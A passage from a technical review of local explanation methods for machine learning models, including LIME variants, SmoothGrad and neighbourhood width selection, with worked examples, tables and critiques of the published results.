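| Zhou and colleagues | Recurrent network, sepsis | 1,000 | 0.18 and 0.26 |
| Zafar and Khan | Random forests, three diseases | 5,000 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Zafar and Khan | Neural networks, three diseases | 5,000 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Tan and colleagues | ResNet-18, photographs | More than 2,000 | About 0.4 |

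Tan and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from each run, so an index of 0.4 means two runs shared about 11 of their 20. The other rows each come from only one or two inputs per dataset, but all of them show disagreement between runs.

LIME's instability comes partly from small numerical errors that change which features it lists. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.50 and 0.48, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.05. The weaker feature then ranks higher in about 39% of runs. If the explanation has room for only one of them, the list changes even though both estimates are reasonable. Reducing these reversals to 5% of runs would take about 34 times as many samples. Zhou and colleagues add that the lasso, which LIME uses to choose features, is known to admit irrelevant ones early, which makes the instability worse.

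Computing time limits how many samples people can take. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *BayLIME* that LIME's running time on an image classifier grew in proportion to the number of samples. Their machine could process only about 100 samples in 20 seconds, and three runs of that size gave visibly different explanations of the same photograph of a dog.

### Choosing the number of samples

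One remedy is to keep sampling until the result is unlikely to change. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a statistical test to decide when to stop. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates at each step and estimates the probability, p, that a new set of samples would reverse their order. If p is above a chosen limit α, it increases the number of samples from n to

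n·(z(α)/z(p))²

and starts again. Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If 1,000 samples give p = 0.2 and the limit is 0.05, S-LIME takes about 3,800. When two features matter equally, no number of samples can settle their order, so the user also sets a maximum.

On the breast tumour data, S-LIME raised the agreement for the top five features from 0.59 to 0.85. The sepsis model was harder to explain because it received 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, or 600 inputs. For two patients, agreement on the top five rose from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. However, S-LIME could use up to 10,000 samples for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis, while ordinary LIME had 1,000. The comparison therefore shows that adaptive sampling works, but it doesn't show that S-LIME gets more from each sample. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear surrogate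 with a few features may be unsuitable for a recurrent network, even if the list of features is stable.

Slack and colleagues' BayesLIME reports uncertainty as well as attributions. It gives each of the surrogate's coefficients a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability under the model's assumptions. In one criminal justice example, LIME gave contradictory explanations with 100 and 2,000 samples. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped at 100 samples, so the feature ranking was still uncertain. At 2,000 samples, they were narrow enough to identify one feature as the most important.

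The intervals also help to plan the sampling. After a small first batch of S samples, BayesLIME estimates how many more it needs:

additional samples = 4·s²/(π·(W/z)²) − S

Here s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, π is the average weight of a sample, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but the formula treats it as the distance from the centre to either end. If s² = 0.02, π = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,340 more samples after a first batch of 200. A second technique, focused sampling, favours samples where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, and it made explanations up to twice as fast to compute.

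"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" reports that its explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and KernelSHAP. The Bayesian calculation alone cannot produce this gain, because with the same samples and weights, BayesLIME's central estimates are identical to LIME's. Any improvement in them must come from which samples it takes, or how many. BayesLIME's intervals cover only uncertainty about the coefficients, which shrinks to zero with unlimited samples even if a straight line describes the model badly. BayesLIME has a separate error term for that misfit.

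### Changing where the samples come from

Other remedies change the samples. Zafar and Khan's DLIME removes the random draw. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the training example closest to the input and fits a linear model to the examples in its cluster. Every run uses the same data, so the runs always agree perfectly, whereas agreement between LIME runs ranged from 0.42 to 0.91 in their experiments.

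Fixing LIME's random seed would also give perfect agreement between runs, without making the explanation any more accurate. Accuracy depends on whether a cluster is a good neighbourhood, which is doubtful. Zafar and Khan used two clusters for each dataset, so one patient's neighbourhood could include a large share of all patients. The hepatitis data had 20 features and only 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training. DLIME also may not make explanations more stable across nearby inputs. Two almost identical patients receive explanations based on entirely different data if their closest training examples fall in different clusters.

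BayLIME keeps LIME's random samples but combines them with prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs or the results of another method. In a simple case with one feature, Zhao and colleagues show that its attribution is

(λ·prior + m·LIME estimate)/(λ + m)

where λ is the number of samples that the prior is worth and m is the effective number of new ones. The prior does not change between runs, so it reduces the variation. For x2 in the two-feature model, a prior worth 50 samples would halve the error of an estimate from 50 new ones, from 0.07 to about 0.035. But if the prior attribution were 0, it would also pull the expected result from 0.42 down to 0.21. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME is significantly more consistent over repeated runs than LIME and less sensitive to the width of LIME's weighting function. Those benefits are only as good as the prior.

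GLIME addresses a problem in LIME, which takes samples far from the input and then gives them little weight. Tan and colleagues use a weight of exp(−k/σ²) for a copy with k patches removed. With σ = 0.25, each removed patch divides the weight by about nine million. For an image with 20 patches, a typical copy loses ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then has far more influence on the fit than the samples do, and it pushes the attributions towards zero.

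One version, GLIME-Binomial, removes fewer patches and weights all copies equally. With many samples, it approaches the same explanation as LIME. Another, GLIME-Gauss, draws Gaussian noise around the input, so it samples a different neighbourhood. Tan and colleagues report that both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's agreement was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000. LIME improved as they increased σ, which supports their diagnosis.

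The size of the gain is less certain. In the default version of image LIME that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a different measure of distance keeps the weights of typical copies well above zero, so the samples keep most of their influence. The sampling formula for GLIME-Binomial is also a problem, because it removes each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/σ²)), which is about one in nine million for σ = 0.25. With 40 patches and 400 copies, it would almost certainly never remove a patch, so every run would fit identical copies of the original image and give a stable but uninformative result. GLIME also fitted the model's outputs better than LIME in these experiments, which suggests the code behaved differently from the formula. With σ = 0.5, the formula removes about 2% of patches and gives a more useful neighbourhood.

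### Comparing the remedies

The published gains do not show which remedy is best, because the studies used different models, data and measures of agreement, and gave LIME different numbers of samples. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of queries to the same model, then measure both agreement between runs and fidelity over the same neighbourhood.

Measuring agreement alone could favour a less accurate method. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME and two other methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply reference attributions. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but came closest to the reference attributions.

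In a 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues compare LIME variants by the steps of LIME they change and the problems they address. They define the stability problem to include changes in the input, the random samples and the underlying model, so two variants listed under "stability" may solve different problems. They also stress that the problems interact. For example, taking more samples can improve stability but makes LIME slower.

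Ordinary LIME is still used despite these remedies. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) compares methods for describing clusters of data, running LIME with a preset number of samples and listing sensitivity to sampling as one of its limitations.

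## How wide should the neighbourhood be?

Taking more samples brings an averaged gradient closer to its expected value, but the width σ determines what that value is. If σ is too small, the average keeps the fluctuation the user wanted to remove, and if it is too large, the average reflects the model's behaviour at inputs quite unlike the one being explained.

### A ripple and a kink

A function with one feature shows both errors:

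f(x) = |x| + 0.01·sin(500x)

At x = 0.1 the output rises by about 1 per unit, apart from the small ripple of the earlier sine example. At x = 0 the underlying slope changes from −1 to 1. The averaged gradient at x = 0.1 is

[2Φ(0.1/σ) − 1] + 5·exp(−(500σ)²/2)·cos(50)

The bracketed term is the averaged gradient of |x| found earlier, and the other term is what remains of the ripple. The last two columns of the table give the maximum rate at which the attribution changes with x.

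| Width σ | Averaged gradient at x = 0.1 | Fastest change within 0.01 of the input | Fastest change at any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 5.82 | 2,500 | unlimited |
| 0.001 | 5.26 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With σ = 0.001, averaging leaves the ripple almost intact. Any σ between about 0.007 and 0.043 gives an average within 2% of 1, the slope a person would read off a plot. With σ = 0.5, 42% of the copies fall below zero, where the slope is −1, and they cancel most of the real slope.

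The attribution's worst-case instability over all inputs falls as the width grows, as the Lipschitz bound suggests. Near x = 0.1, however, the attribution is far steadier at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 0.1, because the wider neighbourhood reaches the kink and the share of copies that cross it changes with x. Widening a neighbourhood can therefore make an explanation less accurate and less stable at some inputs.

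The range of good widths also depends on the input. At x = 0.01, much closer to the kink, a width of 0.005 leaves a ripple that can move the attribution by 0.22 either way. A width of 0.01 removes the ripple but lowers the average to 0.68.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

To measure the two sides of the trade-off, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define two quantities. The first is infidelity:

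infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here Φ is the list of attributions and I is a random perturbation whose distribution the user chooses. Subtracting I from the input changes the output, and the product I·Φ is the change the attributions predict. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction.

Their other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

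max-sensitivity = the maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y within r of x

For the two-feature model at (1, 0.9) with r = 0.2, max-sensitivity is 1 for the plain gradient and 0.16 for the average with σ = 0.5. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, max-sensitivity stays finite at a kink. Yeh and colleagues estimate it from 50 random points near the input, which may not include the worst one.

If the perturbations are Gaussian with width τ, we can find the attributions with the lowest infidelity by least squares. They are the slopes of C-LIME with σ = τ, and for a model without jumps they equal the expected value of SmoothGrad at that width. For any other attributions Φ,

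infidelity of Φ = lowest possible infidelity + τ²·‖Φ − SmoothGrad at width τ‖²

By this measure, the best σ is the size of the changes the explanation is meant to predict. As those changes shrink to zero, the best attributions approach the plain gradient. Yeh and colleagues also prove this for perturbations of one feature at a time.

For the function with a ripple and a kink, the results at x = 0.1 are:

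| Attribution | Infidelity, τ = 0.01 | Infidelity, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.82 (plain gradient) | 0.0024 | 8.2 |
| 1.00 (σ = 0.01) | 0.00006 | 0.36 |
| 0.68 (σ = 0.1) | 0.00007 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 (σ = 0.5) | 0.00013 | 0.18 |

An attribution of 1.00 is best for small changes and 0.16 is best for large ones. The plain gradient is the worst in both columns. It beats an attribution of 1.00 only when τ is below about 0.0024, a fifth of the ripple's wavelength.

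### When smoothing improves both measures

It is natural to expect that each gain in stability costs some fidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that this need not be so.

They show that, for any width, the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood. As with the smoothed model's output, this is because all the noisy copies move with x. The theorem does not guarantee that smoothing lowers sensitivity at x itself. For |x| without the ripple, the gradient at 0.1 does not change when x moves by 0.01, but the averaged gradient with σ = 0.1 changes by up to 0.05.

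The result on infidelity needs conditions:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation ≤ C2/(1 − 2√C1) × average infidelity of the original over the neighbourhood

C1 is small when the model's response to a given perturbation varies little across the neighbourhood, compared with the original attributions' error in predicting that response at x. C2 is the share of the squared prediction error that remains after errors at different copies cancel, so it is at most 1. Smoothing therefore improves fidelity when the model responds consistently across the neighbourhood but its gradient varies.

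The ripple is such a case. At x = 0.1, with σ and τ both 0.01, C1 is about 0.12 and C2 about 0.04. The theorem guarantees that smoothing reduces infidelity to at most 14% of the gradient's average infidelity over the neighbourhood, and the actual figure is 4%.

The paper states the theorem for C1 up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the bound is meaningless once C1 reaches 0.25, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Applying the triangle inequality in the proof is a small change that gives a denominator of (1 − √C1)², which works for any C1 below 1.

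Even when the theorem applies, it only compares smoothing with no smoothing, so it does not identify the best width. With σ = 0.5, the attribution of 0.16 still predicts small changes much better than the plain gradient, but its infidelity is about twice that of the attribution at σ = 0.01.

Yeh and colleagues averaged gradients over 200 samples, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in each pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they multiplied the gradients by the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left max-sensitivity at 1.15. On ImageNet, it lowered max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

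They also varied the radius of the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling. The two measures therefore traded off only at radii larger than the one with the lowest infidelity.

Two choices in the set-up affect how much we can conclude from these figures. The MNIST perturbations replaced the whole digit with a noisy black image, a large change that favours attributions describing more than the input's immediate surroundings. Yeh and colleagues also rescaled each list of attributions to give the best possible fit before measuring infidelity, so their scores depend only on the attributions' relative sizes. All four attributions in the table above would receive the same score, because a single feature has no relative size.

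For some models, no width is too wide. Yeh and colleagues construct one with two features, a and b, whose output depends only on a in some bands of the input space and only on b in the bands between them. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18, so over larger changes b adds about half a unit of output per unit. Averaging the gradient with σ = 1 gives almost exactly (0.5, 0.5), as does any greater width.

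Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion, describing the trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness in gradient explanations as inherent. They disagree largely because they measure faithfulness by the change in expected frequency, so any smoothing that makes a map less grainy counts as a loss. For the function above, removing the ripple is such a loss, although it lowers the infidelity for perturbations of width 0.01 by a factor of about 40. That loss matters to someone who wants to know how the network computes its output, while infidelity is more relevant to someone who wants to predict the output after a visible change.

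### Every explanation fails somewhere

Han and colleagues call their result that a surrogate cannot fit every neighbourhood a "no free lunch" theorem, after similar results in learning theory. It depends on the distance between the model f and the class G of simple models that may serve as surrogates:

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in G can achieve over all inputs

However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). No surrogate in the class has a worst-case error smaller than d(f, G), so the error at the input where the surrogate is most wrong must be at least that large. The same is true of the worst error in any neighbourhood that includes this input.

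For example, suppose the model is |x| for inputs between −1 and 1, and the surrogates are straight lines. The best line is the constant 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.5. The line g(x) = x is a perfect explanation of every positive input but is wrong by 2 at x = −1. Some lines have a smaller error at that point, but every line is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. If the model is a straight line, the distance is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation.

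The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, which may be much greater than the typical error, and the neighbourhood where the surrogate fails may be far from the inputs the user cares about. For example, the failure of the line x at −1 doesn't matter to someone interested in inputs between 0.05 and 0.15. Some explanations can also still be better than others under the theorem. In the table of infidelities, the plain gradient was worse than every average at both widths.

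Researchers need to state which neighbourhood they used. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of perturbations as one of the assumptions that give an attribution its meaning, and they propose that researchers report such assumptions with their results.

### When LIME follows the global pattern

LIME gives nearby samples more weight, but this does not always make its explanations local. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested LIME on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain its predictions at three scattered points. The boundary between the classes runs in quite different directions near the three points, but each surrogate's boundary was close to the straight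 line that best separates the whole dataset.

Laugel and colleagues measured local fidelity by drawing points uniformly from a sphere around the input being explained and comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's. The surrogates agreed with the model less in small spheres than in large ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a local explanation.

We can see why by combining LIME's sampling with its weights. The version that Laugel and colleagues describe draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the data, wherever the explained input happens to be. Suppose the features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sample at distance D from the input gets a weight of exp(−D²/(2ν²)). Multiplying the normal density by this weight gives another Gaussian. For a feature whose value at the input is x, its centre and width are

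centre = x/(1 + ν²), width = ν/√(1 + ν²)

The neighbourhood is therefore shifted from the input towards the mean of the data. Laugel and colleagues give the default bandwidth as ν = 0.75√d for d features. With ten features, an input two standard deviations from the mean (x = 2) gets a neighbourhood with centre 0.30 and width 0.92, which covers most of the dataset and barely includes the input. More features make this worse, because ν grows with √d.

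Without bins or a penalty, LIME's slopes are then the gradient averaged around the shifted centre. For example, suppose the model is |x1 − 1| with ten features, of which only x1 matters. At x1 = 2 the model's slope is 1, as it is everywhere above x1 = 1. LIME's expected slope is −0.55, because most of the sample weight falls below x1 = 1, where the model's slope is −1. With ν = 0.5, LIME's expected slope is 0.82.

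Narrowing the bandwidth helps in this example, but Laugel and colleagues found that it did not always help enough. They compared default LIME, LIME with a bandwidth tuned for each dataset, and their own method, Local Surrogate. Local Surrogate searches spheres of increasing radius around the input until it finds the nearest point that the model puts in the other class. It then samples around that point so that the surrogate learns the closest part of the boundary. The table gives average local fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement.

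| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME, tuned bandwidth | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the artificial half-moons dataset, tuning the bandwidth worked almost as well as moving the samples, so that result is weak evidence that a narrower kernel fails. The four real datasets are stronger evidence, because tuning changed their scores by no more than 0.03. The paper gives the radius of the test spheres as 0.2 in the text but 0.05 in the caption, as a fraction of the distance from the input to the furthest point in the data.

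Local Surrogate also differs from the averaged gradient in that it describes what separates the input from the nearest inputs in the other class. This is useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what would reverse a refusal, but it gives little information about how the model's score responds at the input itself, especially if the boundary is far away.

### When the kernel is too narrow

When LIME's bandwidth is very small, the explanation disappears. *s-LIME: Reconciling Locality and Fidelity in Linear Explanations* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a random forest that classifies wines. With the default bandwidth of 0.75, LIME gave ordinary attributions, but with 0.1 every attribution was zero. Almost all the weight had fallen on the explained input, so the surrogate had practically nothing to fit.

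LIME's ridge penalty adds to the problem, because it pulls the attributions towards zero when the samples carry little weight, as in the image version that Tan and colleagues studied. Suppose the model is f(x) = x, which has a slope of 1, and LIME explains the input 0 using 5,000 samples from a standard normal distribution. With the default penalty of 1, LIME returns a slope of about 0.83 for ν = 0.1, 0.12 for ν = 0.03 and 0.005 for ν = 0.01. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) argues that LIME does not need the penalty, because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and the outputs LIME fits come straight from the model, without noise.

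Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which is unrelated to the S-LIME that chooses the number of samples. Their method draws samples at the desired width and weights them equally, instead of drawing them from a wide distribution and giving most of them little weight. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise to the features, as C-LIME does. For images, it fades each patch toward black by a random amount of up to σ. As σ approaches zero, the slopes approach the gradient with respect to this fading, so the explanation no longer collapses. The method doesn't work for text because it needs features that can change gradually.

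Gaudel and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains. For each method, they used the σ that gave the highest average R². On CIFAR-10, s-LIME scored 0.84 for the AlexNet image classifier and LIME scored 0.55. For a small neural network trained on Compas, a criminal justice dataset, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. But on MNIST, the two methods scored about the same for the VGG16 classifier, at 0.56 and 0.57.

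These scores overstate the difference because each method was tested on its own samples. A smooth model is almost linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a method that can use very small neighbourhoods has an easier task. Stronger evidence comes from models whose important features are known. For a logistic regression on Compas, s-LIME found all the important features, while LIME found 52%.

Decision trees and random forests need wide neighbourhoods. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so s-LIME also returns zeros when σ is small, and it scored no better than LIME on most of these models. For smooth but complex models, the best σ varied greatly between inputs. For three time series given to the same deep network, R² was highest at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, the same widths worked for every input.

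### Choosing the width from the fit

OptiLIME automatically searches for the largest bandwidth for each input that still achieves a minimum R² set by the user. Visani and colleagues found that as LIME's bandwidth grows, repeated runs agree more closely but R² falls. The runs agree more because widely spread samples determine a slope more precisely, and R² falls because a straight line fits a larger piece of a curve less well. Visani and colleagues use "stability" to mean agreement between runs on one input, so their trade-off partly reflects sampling error, which more samples would also reduce.

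The OptiLIME paper applied its method to a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years, using 79 features from 14,407 people, with a target R² of 0.9. For one person, an increase in age from 65 to 66 raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points, while for another, an increase from 49 to 50 raised it by 0.79. The bandwidths chosen for the two people also differed.

The method assumes that R² falls steadily as the bandwidth grows. Visani and colleagues checked this on a smooth function of one feature, where it held closely, but a ripple breaks it. For |x| + 0.01·sin(500x) at x = 0.1, the best line through Gaussian samples has these values:

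| Width σ | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.26 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A straight line fits best in the narrowest neighbourhood, because over such a short distance the ripple itself looks like a steep straight line. Choosing the width with the highest R² would therefore return nearly the plain gradient. OptiLIME's preference for the largest width protects against this. The largest σ with an R² of 0.9 is about 0.067, where the slope is a reasonable 0.86.

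OptiLIME's search could still go wrong. It turns R² into a score that peaks wherever R² equals the target, then looks for the highest peak. For this function, R² equals 0.9 at three widths, about 0.002, 0.021 and 0.067, where the slopes are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.86. All three peaks have the same height, so the search may stop at any of them.

Another risk is judging the fit on the samples that produced it. Han and colleagues recommend the usual machine learning practice of fitting the surrogate on some perturbations, choosing settings such as the width on others, and testing the result on a third set. They knew of no LIME implementation that did this. Skipping this step is more serious with a narrow kernel, because a few samples may carry most of the weight and a linear model with many features can fit them closely by chance.

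### Samples unlike any real input

A wide neighbourhood may also contain inputs that could never occur. Sarpong and Commey list such "off-manifold" perturbations, which lie away from the region that real data occupy, among the common failure modes of attribution methods. Training doesn't prepare a model for these inputs, so its behaviour on them may be unreliable, but it still affects the explanation.

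Suppose two features, x1 and x2, never differ by more than 0.2 in real data, and the model is

f = x1 + x2 + 5·max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.2)

The last term is zero for every real input, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). But independent noise pushes some copies into the region where x1 is much larger than x2. The averaged gradient is (1.39, 0.61) with σ = 0.1 and (2.94, −0.94) with σ = 0.5. The wider average gives x2 a negative attribution, although raising x2 raises the output for every real input.

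Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the earlier image of 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1 moves it a distance of about 39. Nearly all the noisy copies are about that far from the original, so the "neighbourhood" is a thin shell with almost no samples near the original image. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs, two unrelated photographs are about 137 apart. Noise with σ = 0.2 moves the image more than half that distance, but in a random direction, so it produces a grainy picture rather than another photograph.

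Several methods try to keep the samples realistic. DLIME fits its surrogate to actual training examples, but Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may approximate the model badly where the data are sparse. According to Gaudel and colleagues, ALIME helps its neighbourhoods follow the shape of the data by using an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of them.

Realistic samples also have a drawback: they can't separate features that always move together. If x1 and x2 are equal in every sample and the model is 3·x1, then slopes of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all fit perfectly. Only an unrealistic sample, in which x1 changes and x2 does not, shows that the model ignores x2. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs such samples, but leaving them out may be better for predicting how the model will treat real applicants.

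### Widths in practice

For images, the usual advice is to set σ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values. This advice comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who in 2017 compared maps of several photographs at different noise levels. They had no accepted way to score a map, so they judged by eye that this range best balanced sharpness with keeping the structure of the original image. They also noted that the ideal level depends on the image.

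The advice has changed little since. In 2025, Bacha and George recommended noise of 5% to 20% with about 50 samples, based partly on the 2017 advice and partly on maps they made at five noise levels from 0 to 0.5. They used 10% in their main experiments. Those experiments mapped training images, so they are only indirect evidence about maps of the prediction itself. Yeh and colleagues used uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. Its standard deviation is about 0.12, which is also within the usual range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

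LIME has default widths but no agreed way to improve on them. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the best available strategy was to try several kernel settings and see whether the explanations made sense, which they admitted was open to error and bias. A user who keeps adjusting the width until the explanation looks right risks ending up with one that confirms what they already believed. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers were still debating how to choose a reasonable width, and recommends a small one for highly non-linear models.

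A less subjective check is to compute the attributions at several widths and see where they stop changing. For the function with a ripple and a kink, the attribution at x = 0.1 stays close to 1 as σ increases from 0.007 to 0.043. At x = 0.01 there is no such stable range, which is a sign that no single slope describes the model around that input.

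## Does a neighbourhood explanation reveal more about the model than a gradient?

Günther and colleagues ask what an attribution adds for someone who already knows the prediction it explains. They start with the set of all functions the model could be, given what the user knows in advance. This set might be every decision tree of depth three or every differentiable function. The prediction narrows it to functions that match the model's output at that input. The explanation narrows it further, to functions that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex.

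Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Each of n random inputs is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and each function's score is the average of label times output. The complexity is the best score in the set, averaged over many such draws of inputs and labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its outputs agree with the coin tosses only by chance.

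An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative. For a decision tree of depth three, the gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient excludes trees with a threshold exactly at the input, but the remaining trees fit random labels just as well as the full set.

### A line and an almost-line

Suppose the user knows that the model is w·x for some slope w between −1 and 1, and that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The explained input is x = 0, where the output is 0. For one random input, the best score is |x|, because the set contains both w = 1 and w = −1. The complexity is the average of |x|, which is 0.5. The gradient reveals w, so only one function remains and the complexity falls to 0.

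Now suppose the model may also depart from its line by up to 0.01, as the earlier function with a fast ripple does. The complexity is 0.51 both before and after the user sees the gradient. Günther and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, the gradient is always informative for linear functions with bounded coefficients, but never for differentiable functions that only have to stay within a distance ε of such a function, however small ε is.

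The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes its gradient to match the explanation inside a tiny ball around the explained input. The ball is too small to contain any of the random inputs, so the score stays the same whatever gradient the explanation gives.

### The slope that averaging recovers

Averaging works much better for almost-lines. The following bound is not from Günther and colleagues, but it follows from Stein's lemma in a few steps. Write the model as

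f(x) = w·x + b + r(x)

where the remainder r is never larger than ε in size. Since ε now stands for the distance from the line, let z be the Gaussian noise of width σ. The line contributes exactly w to the averaged gradient. By Stein's lemma, the remainder contributes E[z·r(x + z)]/σ². In any direction u of length 1, the size of this error is therefore at most

ε·E|u·z|/σ² = √(2/π)·ε/σ ≈ 0.80·ε/σ

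With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the averaged gradient is within 0.08 of the line's slope. This bound holds in every direction, so it also limits the length of the whole error vector for any number of features. In the one-feature example, knowing the slope to within 0.08 lowers the complexity from 0.51 to at most 0.05.

The bound grows as σ shrinks, so it does not limit the plain gradient. A model that rises steeply by 0.02 right at the input produces nearly the maximum error, while a regular ripple usually produces far less. The same bound applies to C-LIME's expected slopes, even if the model has jumps.

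In practice, sampling adds further error. An almost linear model can have arbitrarily steep gradients at individual points, so no fixed number of SmoothGrad copies is enough for every such model. With only a few features, C-LIME's sampling error is at most about ε/(σ√n), or 0.014 for ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and n = 50 samples.

The bound also holds only if the copies stay where the model is near the line. For |x| + 0.01·sin(500x) at x = 0.1, the nearby line has a slope of 1, but the averaged gradient with σ = 0.1 is 0.68. The error is 0.32, above the bound of 0.08, because 16% of the copies fall on the other side of the kink. A few distant copies can matter because the formula multiplies each copy's remainder by its noise. If the model is up to one unit away from the line at 1% of the copies, those copies can shift the averaged gradient by as much as 0.29.

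### What the user has to know in advance

How much either explanation reveals about the model depends on the set of functions the user starts with. Günther and colleagues prove the plain-gradient results in the table below. The averaged-gradient results follow from short arguments like the one above, and assume that the data extend well beyond the neighbourhood.

| What the user knows about the model | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
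|---|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Informative | Informative |
| Within ε of such a linear function | Not informative | Informative if σ is large enough compared with ε |
| Gradient has a maximum length and changes at a limited rate | Informative | Informative |
| Gradient has a maximum length | Not informative | Slightly informative |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | Not informative | Not informative |

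In the third row, a single gradient is useful because there is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If that rate is at most β, a linear prediction from the gradient is wrong by at most βd²/2 at a distance d from the input. With β = 1, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.005. For the function with the ripple, β is 2,500, so the upper bound on the error at the same distance is 12.5.

For the fourth row, suppose a model of one feature has slopes between −1 and 1. A zero gradient at x = 0 rules out almost nothing, because the output could still rise by almost 2 between x = −1 and x = 1. If the averaged gradient with σ = 0.1 is zero, the slope must be well below 1 over part of the neighbourhood, and the output can rise by at most 1.73. Günther and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods. This result does not carry over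 exactly, but the reduction of 0.27 is proportional to σ, so it disappears as the neighbourhood shrinks.

In the last row, no width is enough, because a differentiable function can have a spike at each random input that is tall enough to match its label but too narrow to affect the average noticeably. A slight change elsewhere then restores the average exactly. Günther and colleagues use a similar argument to show that SHAP, a method from game theory that averages the model's outputs over the whole data distribution, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such trees can give each random input its own tiny region. For trees of limited depth, SHAP becomes informative once n is large enough.

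The test gives only a yes or no, so a tiny reduction in complexity counts as much as a large one. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how simple a set of functions must be for its explanations to be useful in practice. They point out that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so limiting how fast the gradient changes need not restrict users to toy models.

They also consider the objection that a local explanation should only account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that explanation methods themselves probe the model at other inputs, so the result necessarily narrows down how the model could behave there. This is a reasonable defence of the test for someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, but it matters less to someone who only wants the slope at one point, which the gradient gives exactly.

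### Facts that hold over a region

You cannot tell from a single averaged gradient whether a model is close to linear. For example, the models x and x + 5(x − 1)² both have an output and gradient of 1 at x = 1. Their averaged gradients there are also 1 at every sampling width, so trying several widths would not distinguish them. Yet lowering x to 0.5 reduces the first model's output to 0.5 and raises the second's to 1.75.

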